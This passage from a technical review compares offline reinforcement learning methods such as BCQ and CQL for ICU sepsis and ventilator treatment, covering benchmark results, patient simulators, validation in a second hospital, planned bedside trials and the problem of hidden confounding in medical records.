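The learners in the table trained on 10,000 simulated stays in which the estimated clinician policy chose the treatments. The *masked* versions limit their final recommendations to supported treatments, so both rules give them the same value.

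| Policy | Patients with an unsupported treatment | Value under the death rule | Value under the averaging rule | Ceiling without the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ, masked | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ, unmasked | 13.3% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| CQL, masked | 0% | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| CQL, unmasked | 3.6% | 0.762 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
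| Clinicians | 47.6% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random | 98.9% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

BCQ sometimes chooses unsupported treatments because its filter compares treatment frequencies, whereas the benchmark requires a minimum number of cases. If the most common treatment in a state has 30 cases and another has 12, the second has a ratio of 0.4 and passes a τ of 0.3, but it is far below the benchmark's minimum. CQL chooses unsupported treatments in 0.7% of decisions, compared with 3.4% for BCQ.

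Which unmasked method looks better therefore depends on the rule, with BCQ ahead by 0.017 under the averaging rule and CQL ahead by 0.057 under the death rule. With masking, BCQ beats CQL by 0.018 under either rule, and the spread between training runs was only about 0.002. All these versions store their Q-values in a table. A masked neural-network version of CQL reached 0.779, slightly below random treatment under the averaging rule.

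### How many rankings hold

Alif and colleagues count one policy as better than another only if its lower bound on survival is above the other's upper bound. Without the assumption of no hidden benefit, no policy beats the clinicians by this test. Even the best possible policy, at 0.875, falls below the clinicians' upper bound of 0.892. With the assumption, the clinicians' upper bound is 0.782, and masked BCQ beats them by about two percentage points of survival and masked CQL by less than half a point.

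The test without the assumption is stricter on this point than the evidence requires. A true survival rate of 89% under the clinicians is implausible, because MIMIC-III includes the outcomes of their rare treatments and 77% of the patients behind the benchmark survived. The interval ignores the outcomes of rare treatments because it uses only the rows with more than 20 cases. Unmasked BCQ cannot be checked this way, since nobody has treated patients by its rule.

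In a larger test, the team trained 20 methods on each of 50 simulated datasets, which gave 50 policies per dataset. Among pairs where at least one policy used unsupported treatments, 46.3% had a clear winner under the assumption and 6.6% without it. Most of that drop would occur if the losing policy's unsupported treatments had just a tenth of their largest possible hidden benefit, which would leave 24.9% of pairs with a clear winner. For unmasked BCQ, a tenth of that benefit is 0.4 percentage points of survival.

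The team checked the method on another sepsis simulator, whose rules they knew completely. It has 606 patient states and 8 treatments, which combine antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. When they used the true rows for the supported treatments, all 152,237 comparisons that passed the test were right. When they estimated the rows from simulated hospital stays, 10.6% were wrong. The rows in ICU-Sepsis also have to be estimated, from real hospital stays.

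The errors were most common, at 14.4%, in comparisons between two policies that use only supported treatments, such as masked BCQ and masked CQL. Masked BCQ's lead over masked CQL depends on estimated rows, some of which may rest on as few as 21 cases, but not on how the benchmark fills its gaps. In one version of the known simulator, built from 2,000 stays, five methods beat a version of IQL on the estimated benchmark, and all 89 of their certified wins were false.

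The known simulator also shows how much value a policy can lose when it is restricted to treatments the records support. Values run from −1 for death to +1 for discharge, and the best policy is worth 0.437. When the simulated doctors were nearly optimal, the restriction did not lower this value. When they rarely gave vasopressors, even to patients who needed them, the best restricted policy was worth 0.320, compared with 0.158 for the doctors. When they withheld antibiotics, it was worth −0.06, compared with −0.23 for the doctors. No masked learner could close the remaining gap to 0.437 in either case.

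The 19 policies that Alif's team examined in most detail on ICU-Sepsis include neither DQN nor Double DQN, so the study can be used to rank constrained methods against each other but not to tell whether the constraint helped.

### Offline learners in individually simulated patients

In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained DQN and CQL on the same fixed data, then ran both in simulated patients. They built a simulator for each of 110 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III by fitting a neural network and simplified equations of physiology to that patient's record. Each simulator tracks six measurements and responds to three treatments whose doses vary continuously. A stay lasts 96 hours, with a decision every 4.8 hours. The main outcome is a version of the SOFA score, which rates failure across six organ systems from 0 to 24 (lower is better).

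The training data came from an online learner, TRPO-Lagrangian, instead of doctors. This method balances reward against a safety limit, and it trained on each patient's simulator for 200,000 decisions. The finished policy then treated the same patient for five stays, with small random changes to the doses, producing about 100 recorded decisions per patient. DQN, CQL and Guarded CQL were trained only on these records. Guarded CQL adds a second penalty to CQL, for combinations of state and dose far from the centre of the data.

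The table gives the average SOFA score at the end of the stay. In the first test, the shared policies learned from 100 patients and treated 10 new ones. In the second, they learned from 15 patients and treated 15 new ones. Policies that learned from the same patient they later treated appear in separate columns.

| Learner | Test 1: learned from the same patient | Test 1: learned from other patients | Test 2: learned from the same patient | Test 2: learned from other patients |
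|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian (online) | 5.16 | not reported | 6.85 | 7.70 |
| Guarded CQL | 5.82 | 7.06 | 7.73 | 8.87 |
| CQL | 6.55 | 6.98 | 8.65 | 9.08 |
| DQN | 7.81 | 9.34 | 9.72 | 9.77 |

DQN came last in every column. The columns for other patients are closest to the task a hospital faces, and in them CQL beat DQN by 2.4 points in the first test but only 0.7 in the second. Scores differed between patients by about one point, so the second gap is weak evidence that CQL is better. In the first test, the policies that learned from other patients kept blood lactate below the team's safety limit of 4 mmol/L for 79% of the time with DQN, 84% with CQL and 90% with Guarded CQL.

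Wang and colleagues also measured how far each policy's choices were from the nearest recorded ones. DQN's were furthest away, CQL's were closer and Guarded CQL's were closest, as one would expect if extrapolation error caused DQN's poor results. However, the design favours the constrained methods because the data came from a well-trained policy with only slight random variation. The imitation experiment on the simulated robot used similar data, and the unconstrained method failed there too. Behaviour cloning often does well on such data, but the team tested neither it nor BCQ.

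Each simulator was trained on one patient's record, so its response to a dose that this patient never received comes from the simplified equations and the network's extrapolation. The outcomes of DQN's unusual doses are therefore the least trustworthy in the table. The team caution against treating the simulators as exact copies of patients or assuming that the results will transfer to patient care.

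### Two kinds of digital twin

A *digital twin* is a computer model of a patient that researchers can treat in the patient's place. *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) uses one to compare DQN, Double DQN, fitted Q-iteration, CQL and BCQ, all trained in one pipeline with the same data, rewards and discount factor.

The study used 10,000 simulated patients instead of hospital records. Each patient had ten features scaled between 0 and 1 and up to 50 decision points, with a choice of five treatments at each, including a placebo. Simulated doctors chose cautiously and with some variation. For example, they were more likely to give a glucose-lowering drug when glucose was high. The reward combined closeness to normal values, improvement and the cost of treatment.

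The twin is a set of five neural networks that learned from these artificial data to predict a patient's next state, plus another network that predicts the reward. Qin's team scored the policies in the twin, although they could have used the program that generated the patients to compute each policy's true result. The twin explained 83% of the variation in the next state. Its reward network explained 89% of the variation in rewards overall but only 67% for the placebo.

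| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 37.73 | 11.01 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 37.51 | 11.61 |
| Double DQN | 36.71 | 11.57 |
| DQN | 36.70 | 11.02 |
| CQL | 16.26 | 36.63 |

BCQ and the three unconstrained methods are effectively tied, although Qin and colleagues describe BCQ as the best on every metric. The 95% interval for BCQ's return, 35.3 to 39.5, includes the scores of all three unconstrained methods, and every method passed the safety rules in 99.9% of steps. A tie is plausible because, with five treatments and varied doctors, the data probably cover most choices well, which leaves little for a constraint to correct.

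CQL's failure is harder to explain. Its standard deviation is more than three times that of the other methods, which suggests that some of its runs did very badly. A penalty too strong for the scale of the rewards could cause this. Here CQL did much worse than DQN despite good coverage, but one setting in an artificial population is weak evidence of how often this happens.

The twins in the ventilation study by Yu and colleagues have a firmer basis. They use equations for airflow, gas exchange and blood flow, with starting conditions calibrated on patients in Aachen. Because they were not trained on the MIMIC records used to train the policies, they do not share the gaps in those records. Yu's team measured each policy's compliance with the safe limits and how often it reduced driving pressure, a sign of strain on the lungs.

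| Policy | Reduced driving pressure | Patients out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 40.8% | 40 |
| Clinicians | 37.8% | 37 |
| CQL | 33.7% | 33 |
| Double DQN | 20.4% | 20 |

Double DQN did clearly worse than both constrained methods, as it did on the safe limits. BCQ beat the clinicians by only three patients. It also beat CQL, by seven ventilated patients in these twins, by 1.8 points of survival on ICU-Sepsis, and by a large gap in Qin's study that may reflect poor settings for CQL. The estimates from records in Yu's study, however, had favoured CQL.

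### What practice in the simulator adds

A fair comparison of online and offline learning has to test both on the same simulated patients. Choudhary's team trained several online learners on ICU-Sepsis, including tabular versions of Q-learning and DQN. The table compares their results with those of the masked offline learners from Alif's study, which used a later version of the benchmark with nearly identical reference values.

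| Policy | Simulated stays used for learning | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | none | 0.78 |
| CQL, offline | 10,000 | 0.786 |
| BCQ, offline | 10,000 | 0.803 |
| Q-learning, online | about 286,000 | 0.84 |
| DQN, online | about 242,000 | 0.86 |
| Best possible | none | 0.88 |

Online DQN closed more than three quarters of the gap between the clinicians and the best possible policy. BCQ closed less than a quarter, and CQL almost none. An algorithm that does badly on fixed records can thus outperform BCQ and CQL when it can test its choices.

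Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since DQN learned from 24 times as many stays as BCQ. DQN needed about 14 times as many patients as the benchmark's makers had to build the whole simulator, not counting the trial runs they used to tune its settings. The averaging rule also lets a learner start by choosing at random without losing more patients than the clinicians do. Under the death rule, 99% of the patients it treated at random would die.

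MedGym offers a second comparison, in which the online learners trained on a shared simulator built from the 15 training patients and then treated the 15 new ones. TRPO-Lagrangian had an average final SOFA score of 7.70, compared with 8.87 for Guarded CQL, 9.08 for CQL and 9.77 for DQN. Four other online methods with the same fixed decision times scored between 7.60 and 8.68, so all five did better than every offline learner. The online methods also had far more experience. TRPO-Lagrangian trained on 200,000 decisions, the equivalent of 10,000 complete stays, while the offline learners had about 1,500 decisions from 75 stays.

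Neither comparison isolates the effect of interaction, because the algorithms and the amounts of data also differ. Qin's team came closer to a matched design by also training DQN, Double DQN, fitted Q-iteration and CQL on a live stream of simulated patients. For this stage they reported how often each method requested expert help, how fast it ran and how often it passed the safety rules. They did not report returns, so their results cannot show whether the extra learning improved treatment.

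Wang's team also built simulators from a synthetic dataset of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. In these simulators, Guarded CQL outscored the online learner, TRPO-Lagrangian. Among policies that learned from other patients, Guarded CQL kept mean arterial pressure at 65 mmHg or more for 65% of the time, compared with 53% for TRPO-Lagrangian. When each policy learned from the patient it treated, the figures were 86% and 78%. This measure does not penalize pressures above the target range of 65 to 80 mmHg, so a policy can improve its score by raising blood pressure too far.

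## Do the learned policies hold up in other hospitals?

Most of the policies described so far learned from patients at one Boston hospital, and researchers then scored them on other patients at the same hospital. In *external validation*, researchers train a policy on one database, freeze it and score it on patients from other hospitals in a second database. The two databases are usually MIMIC and eICU.

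As in the first hospital, researchers can compare the policy's recommendations with the treatments patients received and estimate its value with WIS or FQE. These estimates are no more reliable than they were there. For WIS, researchers should refit the model of clinicians' behavior on the second database, because the weights compare the policy with the clinicians who treated those patients.

### What changes between databases

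Four studies trained a policy on data from one place and scored it on data from another. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) used tabular Q-learning on MIMIC-III to build a ventilator policy called VentAI, then scored it on eICU. In *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a BCQ policy, EZ-Vent, on eICU and tested it on MIMIC-IV.

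The other two studies used CQL. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on MIMIC-IV to dose steroids, which dampen inflammation, and evaluated it on eICU. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to dose a sedative, using data from patients in Seoul, and tested it on data from patients in Salzburg, Austria.

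The three studies that used both MIMIC and eICU found large differences between their two groups of patients.

| Study and measure | MIMIC | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| VentAI: deaths in hospital | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| VentAI: organ failure score (SOFA) at admission | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| VentAI: tidal volume (mL/kg) | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| EZ-Vent: deaths in hospital | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| EZ-Vent: tidal volume (mL/kg) | 7.2 | 7.8 |
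| Steroids: deaths | 38.6% | 32.3% |
| Steroids: SOFA score at the start | 6 | 9 |
| Steroids: received a steroid on day 1 | 62.8% | 46.5% |

Whether MIMIC or eICU has the sicker patients depends on each study's inclusion rules. The severity scores may also not be comparable between the two databases. In the VentAI study, eICU patients had much lower organ failure scores than MIMIC patients but died more often. One possible reason is that missing measurements usually count as normal in this score.

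Hospitals also record different measurements. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) compares the databases used to build a ventilator policy. Driving pressure is available 99% of the time in MIMIC-IV but only 61% in eICU, while arterial oxygen saturation is available 54% of the time in MIMIC-IV and 97% in eICU. A policy that learned to rely on driving pressure in MIMIC-IV, which comes from a Boston hospital, would often have to use an estimated value elsewhere.

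In the EZ-Vent study, two thirds of the eICU patients had missing values, and for the typical patient among them the team filled in 87% of the data. In MIMIC-IV, a third of patients had missing values, with 72% filled in. The team used the most recent earlier measurement or, if there was none, the next one taken, which a doctor at the bedside would not have yet.

### Why support changes with the hospital

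BCQ and CQL both keep a policy close to the decisions of the clinicians who produced the training data, and clinicians in another hospital may have different habits. For instance, a policy might learn from the four-dose example at hospital A, while similar patients at hospital B receive the doses in different proportions.

| Dose | Hospital A | Hospital B | Q-value learned at A |
|---|---|---|---|
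| None | 60% | 65% | 0.50 |
| Low | 30% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Medium | 8% | 5% | 0.40 |
| High | 2% | 25% | 0.90 (true value 0.20) |

With τ at 0.3, BCQ recommends the low dose. At hospital B that dose is only 0.08 times as common as no drug, so a filter trained there would have rejected it. The policy is also harder to evaluate at hospital B, where a patient who received the low dose in two consecutive windows has a WIS weight of 400, compared with 11 at hospital A. The estimate at B therefore depends on very few patients.

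Refitting BCQ's clinician model on hospital B's records would make the filter match local practice, but it could also make the policy dangerous. The new filter would allow the high dose, which is 0.38 times as common there as no drug. BCQ would then choose that dose, because the filter at hospital A had excluded it without correcting its inflated Q-value of 0.90. Researchers who refit the filter therefore have to retrain the Q-values too, and they are then testing a new policy.

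CQL has no filter to refit. With α at 0.05, training at hospital A had already lowered the high dose's value to 0.11, so the policy would still recommend the low dose at hospital B. But CQL would also keep that low value if hospital B's records showed that the high dose worked well. Neither method offers much protection for kinds of patients that hospital A never treated, because BCQ's clinician model has to extrapolate what doctors would do for them, and CQL applied its penalty only to patients in hospital A's records.

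In the steroid study, the CQL policy differed more from clinicians in eICU than in MIMIC-IV. On the first day in MIMIC-IV, it recommended steroids for 55.4% of patients, and clinicians gave them to 62.8%. In eICU, the figures were 21.5% and 46.5%, so the gap grew from 7 to 25 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy waits for clearer signs before starting treatment, but it may instead be reacting unpredictably to patients unlike those in Boston. They plotted the patient states from both databases in two dimensions and found that the two sets largely overlapped, though they acknowledged that this does not prove the policy transfers.

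### Scores in the second hospital

In all four studies, the policy scored better than the clinicians in the second database. The table lists the policy's score before the clinicians'.

| Policy and score | Training source | Second source | Score at the training source | Score at the second source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentAI (Q-learning), WIS | MIMIC-III, 11,943 ventilation episodes | eICU, 25,086 episodes | 83.3 vs 51.1 | 84.1 vs 51.1 |
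| EZ-Vent (BCQ), estimated deaths | eICU, 21,595 patients | MIMIC-IV, 5,105 patients | 12.1% vs 14.3% | 29.1% vs 30.6% |
| Dexmedetomidine (CQL), FQE | Seoul, 2,531 admissions | Salzburg, 274 admissions | 0.39 vs −0.05 | 0.19 vs −0.44 |
| Dexmedetomidine (CQL), WIS | the same | the same | −0.48 vs 0.28 | 0.92 vs −0.25 |
| Steroids (CQL), FQE | MIMIC-IV, 3,070 patients | eICU, 372 patients | 1.94 vs 1.84 | 1.82 vs 1.71 |

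VentAI's large lead depends on how Peine and colleagues scored the clinicians. They used a score of 51.1 for both databases, which came from a model of the clinicians. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, that score would mean that about 24% of patients died, but only 13.2% of the eICU patients died in hospital. The eICU patients' recorded outcomes average about 74 before discounting, and using that average as the clinicians' score would cut VentAI's lead from 33 points to about 10. Peine and colleagues do not report whether they refitted the clinician model on eICU for the WIS weights.

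Even a 10-point lead is doubtful, because VentAI has no constraint to keep it close to the treatments in its data. It has 650 patient states and 343 combinations of ventilator settings, or about 223,000 pairs, but the MIMIC-III episodes provide only about 177,000 windows, too few to cover every pair. For two patients who had died, one of them aged 82, the system estimated rewards of +96 and +98, equivalent to a 98% and 99% chance of survival with better settings.

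EZ-Vent's gains are smaller and easier to believe, but the evaluation fails a basic check on eICU, where random ventilator settings kept patients' oxygen and blood pressure in the target range more often than the physicians did. Random settings also had a lower estimated mortality (15.2%) than always using the most common setting (17.5%). On MIMIC-IV, random settings came last, as expected, and the policy's lead was 1.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they refitted the clinician model for these weights. They also put the physicians' mortality on eICU at 14.3%, although 18.2% of the cohort died.

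Both ventilator policies passed external validation, but they differ from clinicians in opposite directions on two of the three settings. VentAI chose lower tidal volumes than the clinicians and avoided the lowest pressures at the end of a breath (PEEP), while EZ-Vent chose higher tidal volumes and lower PEEP. Both recommended high oxygen levels less often. The rewards may explain part of the difference, because EZ-Vent was also rewarded for keeping blood pressure in range, and high PEEP can lower blood pressure.

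At the training hospital in Seoul, FQE rated the dexmedetomidine policy far above the clinicians, while WIS rated it below them. The reward was +1 for a stay without delirium and −1 if delirium occurred. WIS gave the Seoul clinicians a score of 0.28, close to the average of their patients' recorded outcomes, while FQE gave them −0.05. FQE's error of 0.33 is three quarters of the lead it gave the policy. In Salzburg, the corresponding error was 0.19 and the lead was 0.62.

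The WIS scores for the policy are no more reliable. The effective sample size was 3.3 admissions in Seoul and 8 in Salzburg, and the confidence interval in Salzburg reaches 2.67, although no patient can score above 1. Lee and colleagues say these samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. They modeled the clinicians' habits from six patient characteristics that both hospitals recorded, but do not state whether they fitted a separate model for Salzburg.

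The Salzburg records also lack the bedside test and the clinical notes that the team used to identify delirium in Seoul. The team instead counted patients who received certain delirium drugs, adding clonidine, which European doctors commonly use for the condition. By these definitions, 32% of the Seoul admissions and 61% of the Salzburg admissions involved delirium, so some of the difference probably comes from how delirium was identified. Three of the policy's 35 inputs were also missing in Salzburg.

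The steroid scores cannot be right on either database. With a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death, the MIMIC-IV clinicians' average was about 0.23, but their FQE score is 1.84. The team also tested a reward with daily bonuses of up to 0.15 for improvement, but even if every patient earned the maximum on all seven days, the clinicians' average would be about 1.3. The error in their score is therefore at least five times the policy's lead of 0.10. The MIMIC-IV clinicians also have a higher FQE score than the eICU clinicians, although more eICU patients survived. Refitting a clinician model was not an issue in this study because FQE doesn't use importance weights.

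Both groups in the steroid study include only patients who received a steroid at some point, yet the policy recommends no steroid more often than clinicians do. A policy can choose a common option each day and still produce a course of treatment that no recorded patient had, such as a whole stay without steroids. CQL's penalty does not detect this because it is applied to each day's choice separately.

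These studies tested only the policies' recommendations and estimated values in the second database. In *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026) merged MIMIC-III and eICU into one set of 27,799 stays and did not test transfer. Their policy chooses between no treatment, fluids, vasopressors and both. They trained it with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded treatments but gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected.

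This policy reached an accuracy of 80%, measured as agreement with the recorded treatment, so a policy that always copied the clinicians would score 100%. A plain BCQ baseline reached 60%, and BCQ with the same attention layer, which learns which measurements matter most, reached 74%. Adding two models trained to predict the clinicians' choices raised the policy's accuracy to 83%. The plain BCQ baseline recommended fluids in only 3% of the cases in which clinicians gave fluids alone. The team trained on both databases together, so it had no second clinician model to fit, and the results do not show how the policy would perform in an unfamiliar hospital.

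In *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), the critical-care researcher Azra Bihorac examines a ventilator system developed on 3,002 adults and evaluated entirely on recorded care. Patients whose care resembled the system's recommendations had 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 in Seoul, and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Bihorac points out that clinicians may agree with the system more often when a patient is easy to manage, which would produce the same pattern even if the advice had no benefit.

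The commentary *ABC’S of AI* describes OVISS, a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients that derived a rule for when to start the drug vasopressin in septic shock. The study projected that following the rule would lower the odds of death by 19%, but nobody has observed that reduction in patients treated by the rule.

### Tests at the bedside

As of late 2026, no published study has measured patient outcomes when intensive-care clinicians follow a policy trained with BCQ or CQL. Prospective studies of AI in intensive care are rare in general. *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* cites a 2021 review in which only 18 of 494 studies were prospective.

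The most advanced test of CQL is IntelliLung, whose protocol appeared in September 2026. The policy was trained on 10,057 stays in MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, a Swiss database. Theilen and colleagues plan to include 530 adults who need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, and ethics committees in Germany, Spain and Poland have approved the study. The software will read each patient's data in real time and recommend ventilator settings, but clinicians will not see the recommendations. The researchers have not yet reported results.

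The main measure is the share of time during which the clinicians' settings fall within the range that the software recommends. This will show whether the system works with live hospital data, and whether CQL stays close to clinicians' choices in hospitals that contributed nothing to its training. It cannot show whether the advice is good, because a low score could mean that the advice is either worse or better than the clinicians' own choices. The team will also follow patients for 180 days, but since nobody will act on the recommendations, any link with outcomes will only be an association. The team intends the study to prepare for trials in which clinicians do see the advice.

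The AI Clinician, which uses neither BCQ nor CQL, reached the planning stage earlier. According to the UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an ethics committee approved a study at two National Health Service trusts in January 2022. The system would first run silently, and in a second stage researchers would show clinicians its recommendations to find out whether they accepted the tool. FindaTrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives an expected enrolment of 15 patients, and DecenTrialz's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* lists the study's status as unknown.

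In a second study, intensive-care doctors would evaluate the AI Clinician while it runs in real time. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, at two sites. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study as not yet recruiting. Neither study has published results.

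## Which faults in the records can neither method correct?

BCQ and CQL protect a policy against choosing treatments that are missing from the records, but they can't correct misleading data about treatments clinicians gave often. If the records of thousands of patients make a drug look harmful, both methods will learn that it is, even if something else caused the bad outcomes.

### A good drug that looks harmful

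Suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, but half of them are sicker than their measurements suggest. Doctors can tell which half from signs that nobody records, such as cold, mottled skin. A drug helps both groups, but the doctors give it mostly to the sicker one.

| Patients | Number | Received the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sick | 500 | 50 | 94% | 90% |
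| Sicker | 500 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 450 | 55% | 81% |

Survival would be 72% if everyone received the drug and 65% if nobody did, but the database contains only the last row, in which the drug seems to lower survival by 26 percentage points. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) explains that selecting the patients who received a treatment also changes the mix of unrecorded factors among them. A *hidden confounder* is an unrecorded factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

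Both options are common here, so BCQ with τ at 0.3 allows both and chooses to give no drug. CQL with α at 0.05 changes each value by less than 0.002 and makes the same choice, as would ordinary Q-learning. Under this policy 65% of patients survive, compared with 69% under the doctors' decisions.

Off-policy evaluation would not detect the loss. WIS and FQE would both estimate the policy's survival rate at 81%, with an effective sample size of 550. This would look like a solid gain of 12 points, but the policy actually lowers survival by 4 points. More records from the same hospital would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

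Constraining a policy to stay close to clinicians' choices reduces the effect of hidden confounding in states with one dominant treatment. If clinicians had given the drug to 80% of the patients in this state, withholding it would have a ratio of 0.25, and BCQ would exclude that option however well the untreated patients did. The constraint does not help where clinicians are divided, which is where a learned policy has the most room to improve care.

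### Hiding variables on purpose

*Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) treats hidden confounding as a separate problem from poor coverage of actions, and notes that CQL's values cannot account for it. Researchers can test this by removing variables they know matter. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how Oberst and Sontag hid blood glucose and diabetes from a learner in a sepsis simulator. They allowed the learner only actions that appeared in the data, much like tabular BCQ, but off-policy evaluation still overestimated the learned policy's value.

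In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) did the same with real records of fluid and vasopressor treatment from a database of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They removed up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnoses, before training. Their measure of confounding, Γ, is the largest factor by which the probability of a treatment changes with the hidden variable, so 1 means no confounding. They scored the policies with a doubly robust estimator that had access to the removed variables, and higher scores are better.

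| Hidden from the learner | Γ | BCQ | Cloning | CQL | Delphic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 62.6 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Weight | 8.3 | 60.1 | 64.2 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
| Age | 48.2 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| All 14 variables | about 200 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

CQL beat cloning by 2.8 points with no variables hidden, but the lead disappeared once age was hidden. With all 14 variables hidden, CQL lost 8.9 points, BCQ 8.0 and cloning only 5.8. Methods that learn from outcomes lose more when those outcomes are misleading. BCQ also scored below cloning in all 16 settings tested, including the one with no variables hidden, so confounding cannot be its only difficulty on these data. Factors the hospital never recorded still affect every score in the table.

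The team's own method trains several models that all fit the records but assume different hidden factors. Where the models' estimates of a treatment's value differ, the method lowers the target that CQL would use. In a sepsis simulator with hidden diabetes, the estimates differed most for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on the diabetes. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, these differences do not shrink with more data.

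### Planning for the worst case

Another approach is to assume a limit on how strongly hidden factors could influence doctors, then calculate how bad each treatment could be within that limit. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) builds this into fitted Q-iteration. It assumes that knowing the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of a treatment by at most Λ. In the drug example, the doctors' overall odds of giving the drug are 45 to 55, or 0.82, and their odds for the less sick group are 1 to 9, or 0.11, so Λ must be at least about 7.4 to cover the difference.

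Ordinary fitted Q-iteration sets a treatment's value to the average of its targets y. The robust version mixes in the average of the worst ones:

$$Q(s,a)=c\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid s,a]+(1-c)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\mid s,a,\ y\text{ in the lowest }\tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}\Big],\qquad c=\beta(a|s)+\frac{1-\beta(a|s)}{\Lambda}$$

With Λ at 2, the value of a drug that 45% of patients received is 72.5% of the overall average plus 27.5% of the average for the worst third. The weight on the overall average, c, is smaller for rare treatments, so the method lowers their values more, somewhat as CQL does. But it also lowers the values of common treatments, where CQL's penalty has little effect.

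In the drug example, a Λ of 7.4 gives a worst-case survival rate of 29% with the drug and 49% without it, so the robust policy would still withhold the drug. The best-case rates are 76% with the drug and 88% without it. These ranges contain the true rates of 72% and 65%, but they overlap, so the researcher can see that the records cannot settle which option is better. The method gives a reliable lower limit on survival but cannot recover unrecorded information.

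*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a Λ by assuming that everyone who received a different treatment would have had the lowest possible reward and the worst next state. In the example, this gives lower limits of 25% for the drug and 45% for no drug. A treatment that only 2% of patients received could never have a lower limit above 2%, however well it worked.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou's limits hold only if the hidden factors are *memoryless*, meaning that they depend on the past only through the current recorded state. A patient's passing distress may meet this condition. Frailty meets it only if the state contains good substitutes for it, and lasting social disadvantage usually doesn't meet it. Researchers can look for violations by testing whether older history helps predict the next state. In the MIMIC-III sepsis data, the two previous time windows did help,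 so the team added them to the state.

The data do not determine Λ either. The team estimated a plausible value by leaving out each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the doctors' estimated odds changed. The 90th percentile of these changes was a factor of 1.42, and the 99th was 2.48. Choosing a Λ of 2.5 therefore assumes that no hidden factor influences doctors much more than the strongest recorded ones.

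The gap between the true value and the lower limit grows with the number of decisions, because each window's pessimistic value is used to calculate the value of the window before it. In a simple linear model, the gap grows in proportion to the number of windows if patients tend to return to a stable condition, but it can grow exponentially if deviations from that condition tend to increase. With more than two treatments, the limits are also looser than the assumptions require.

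The method helped modestly in a simulated health problem with five decisions and a Λ of about 2. Always giving a moderate treatment scored 0, while ordinary fitted Q-iteration always chose an aggressive treatment and scored −2.34. The robust version scored −2.01 with Λ set to 2. Its best score, −1.57, came with Λ set to 4 and the previous state included, and closed about a third of the gap between ordinary fitted Q-iteration and always giving the moderate treatment. The hidden factor in this simulation persisted over time, which violates the memoryless assumption.

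On the MIMIC-III patients, a larger Λ moved the policy from fluids alone towards vasopressors, although the doctors in the records had relied much more on fluids. Protection against confounding can thus move a policy away from clinicians' habits, while BCQ and CQL keep it close to them. Bruns-Smith and Zhou cite clinical studies that favour limiting fluids, but they present the case as an illustration and did not estimate whether more patients would survive.

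### Doctors who stop treatment because the patient is dying

Doctors lower a vasopressor dose when a patient recovers, but also when they switch a dying patient to comfort care. The database records both as a falling dose. Guidelines for septic shock call for more support when lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, is high, but doctors often withdraw support from the patients with the highest lactate. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, call it *toxic mimicry* when a model copies this pattern as if it were good treatment.

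Ren and Liao trained two models on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using 44 measurements and 4-hour windows. MedDT is a Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the doctor's next dose from earlier measurements, rewards and doses. HCT-RL doesn't take earlier doses as input. It gives more weight to unusual doses and combines CQL's penalty with a term that rewards imitation. They then altered measurements in test patients' records and observed how the recommended doses changed.

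| Change to the records | Appropriate response | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in creatinine, a kidney marker | Almost none | Average change of 0.060 | Average change of 0.032 |
| Lactate set to 15 levels, from low to very high | More treatment | Fell by about 15%, then partly recovered | Rose steadily by about 10% |
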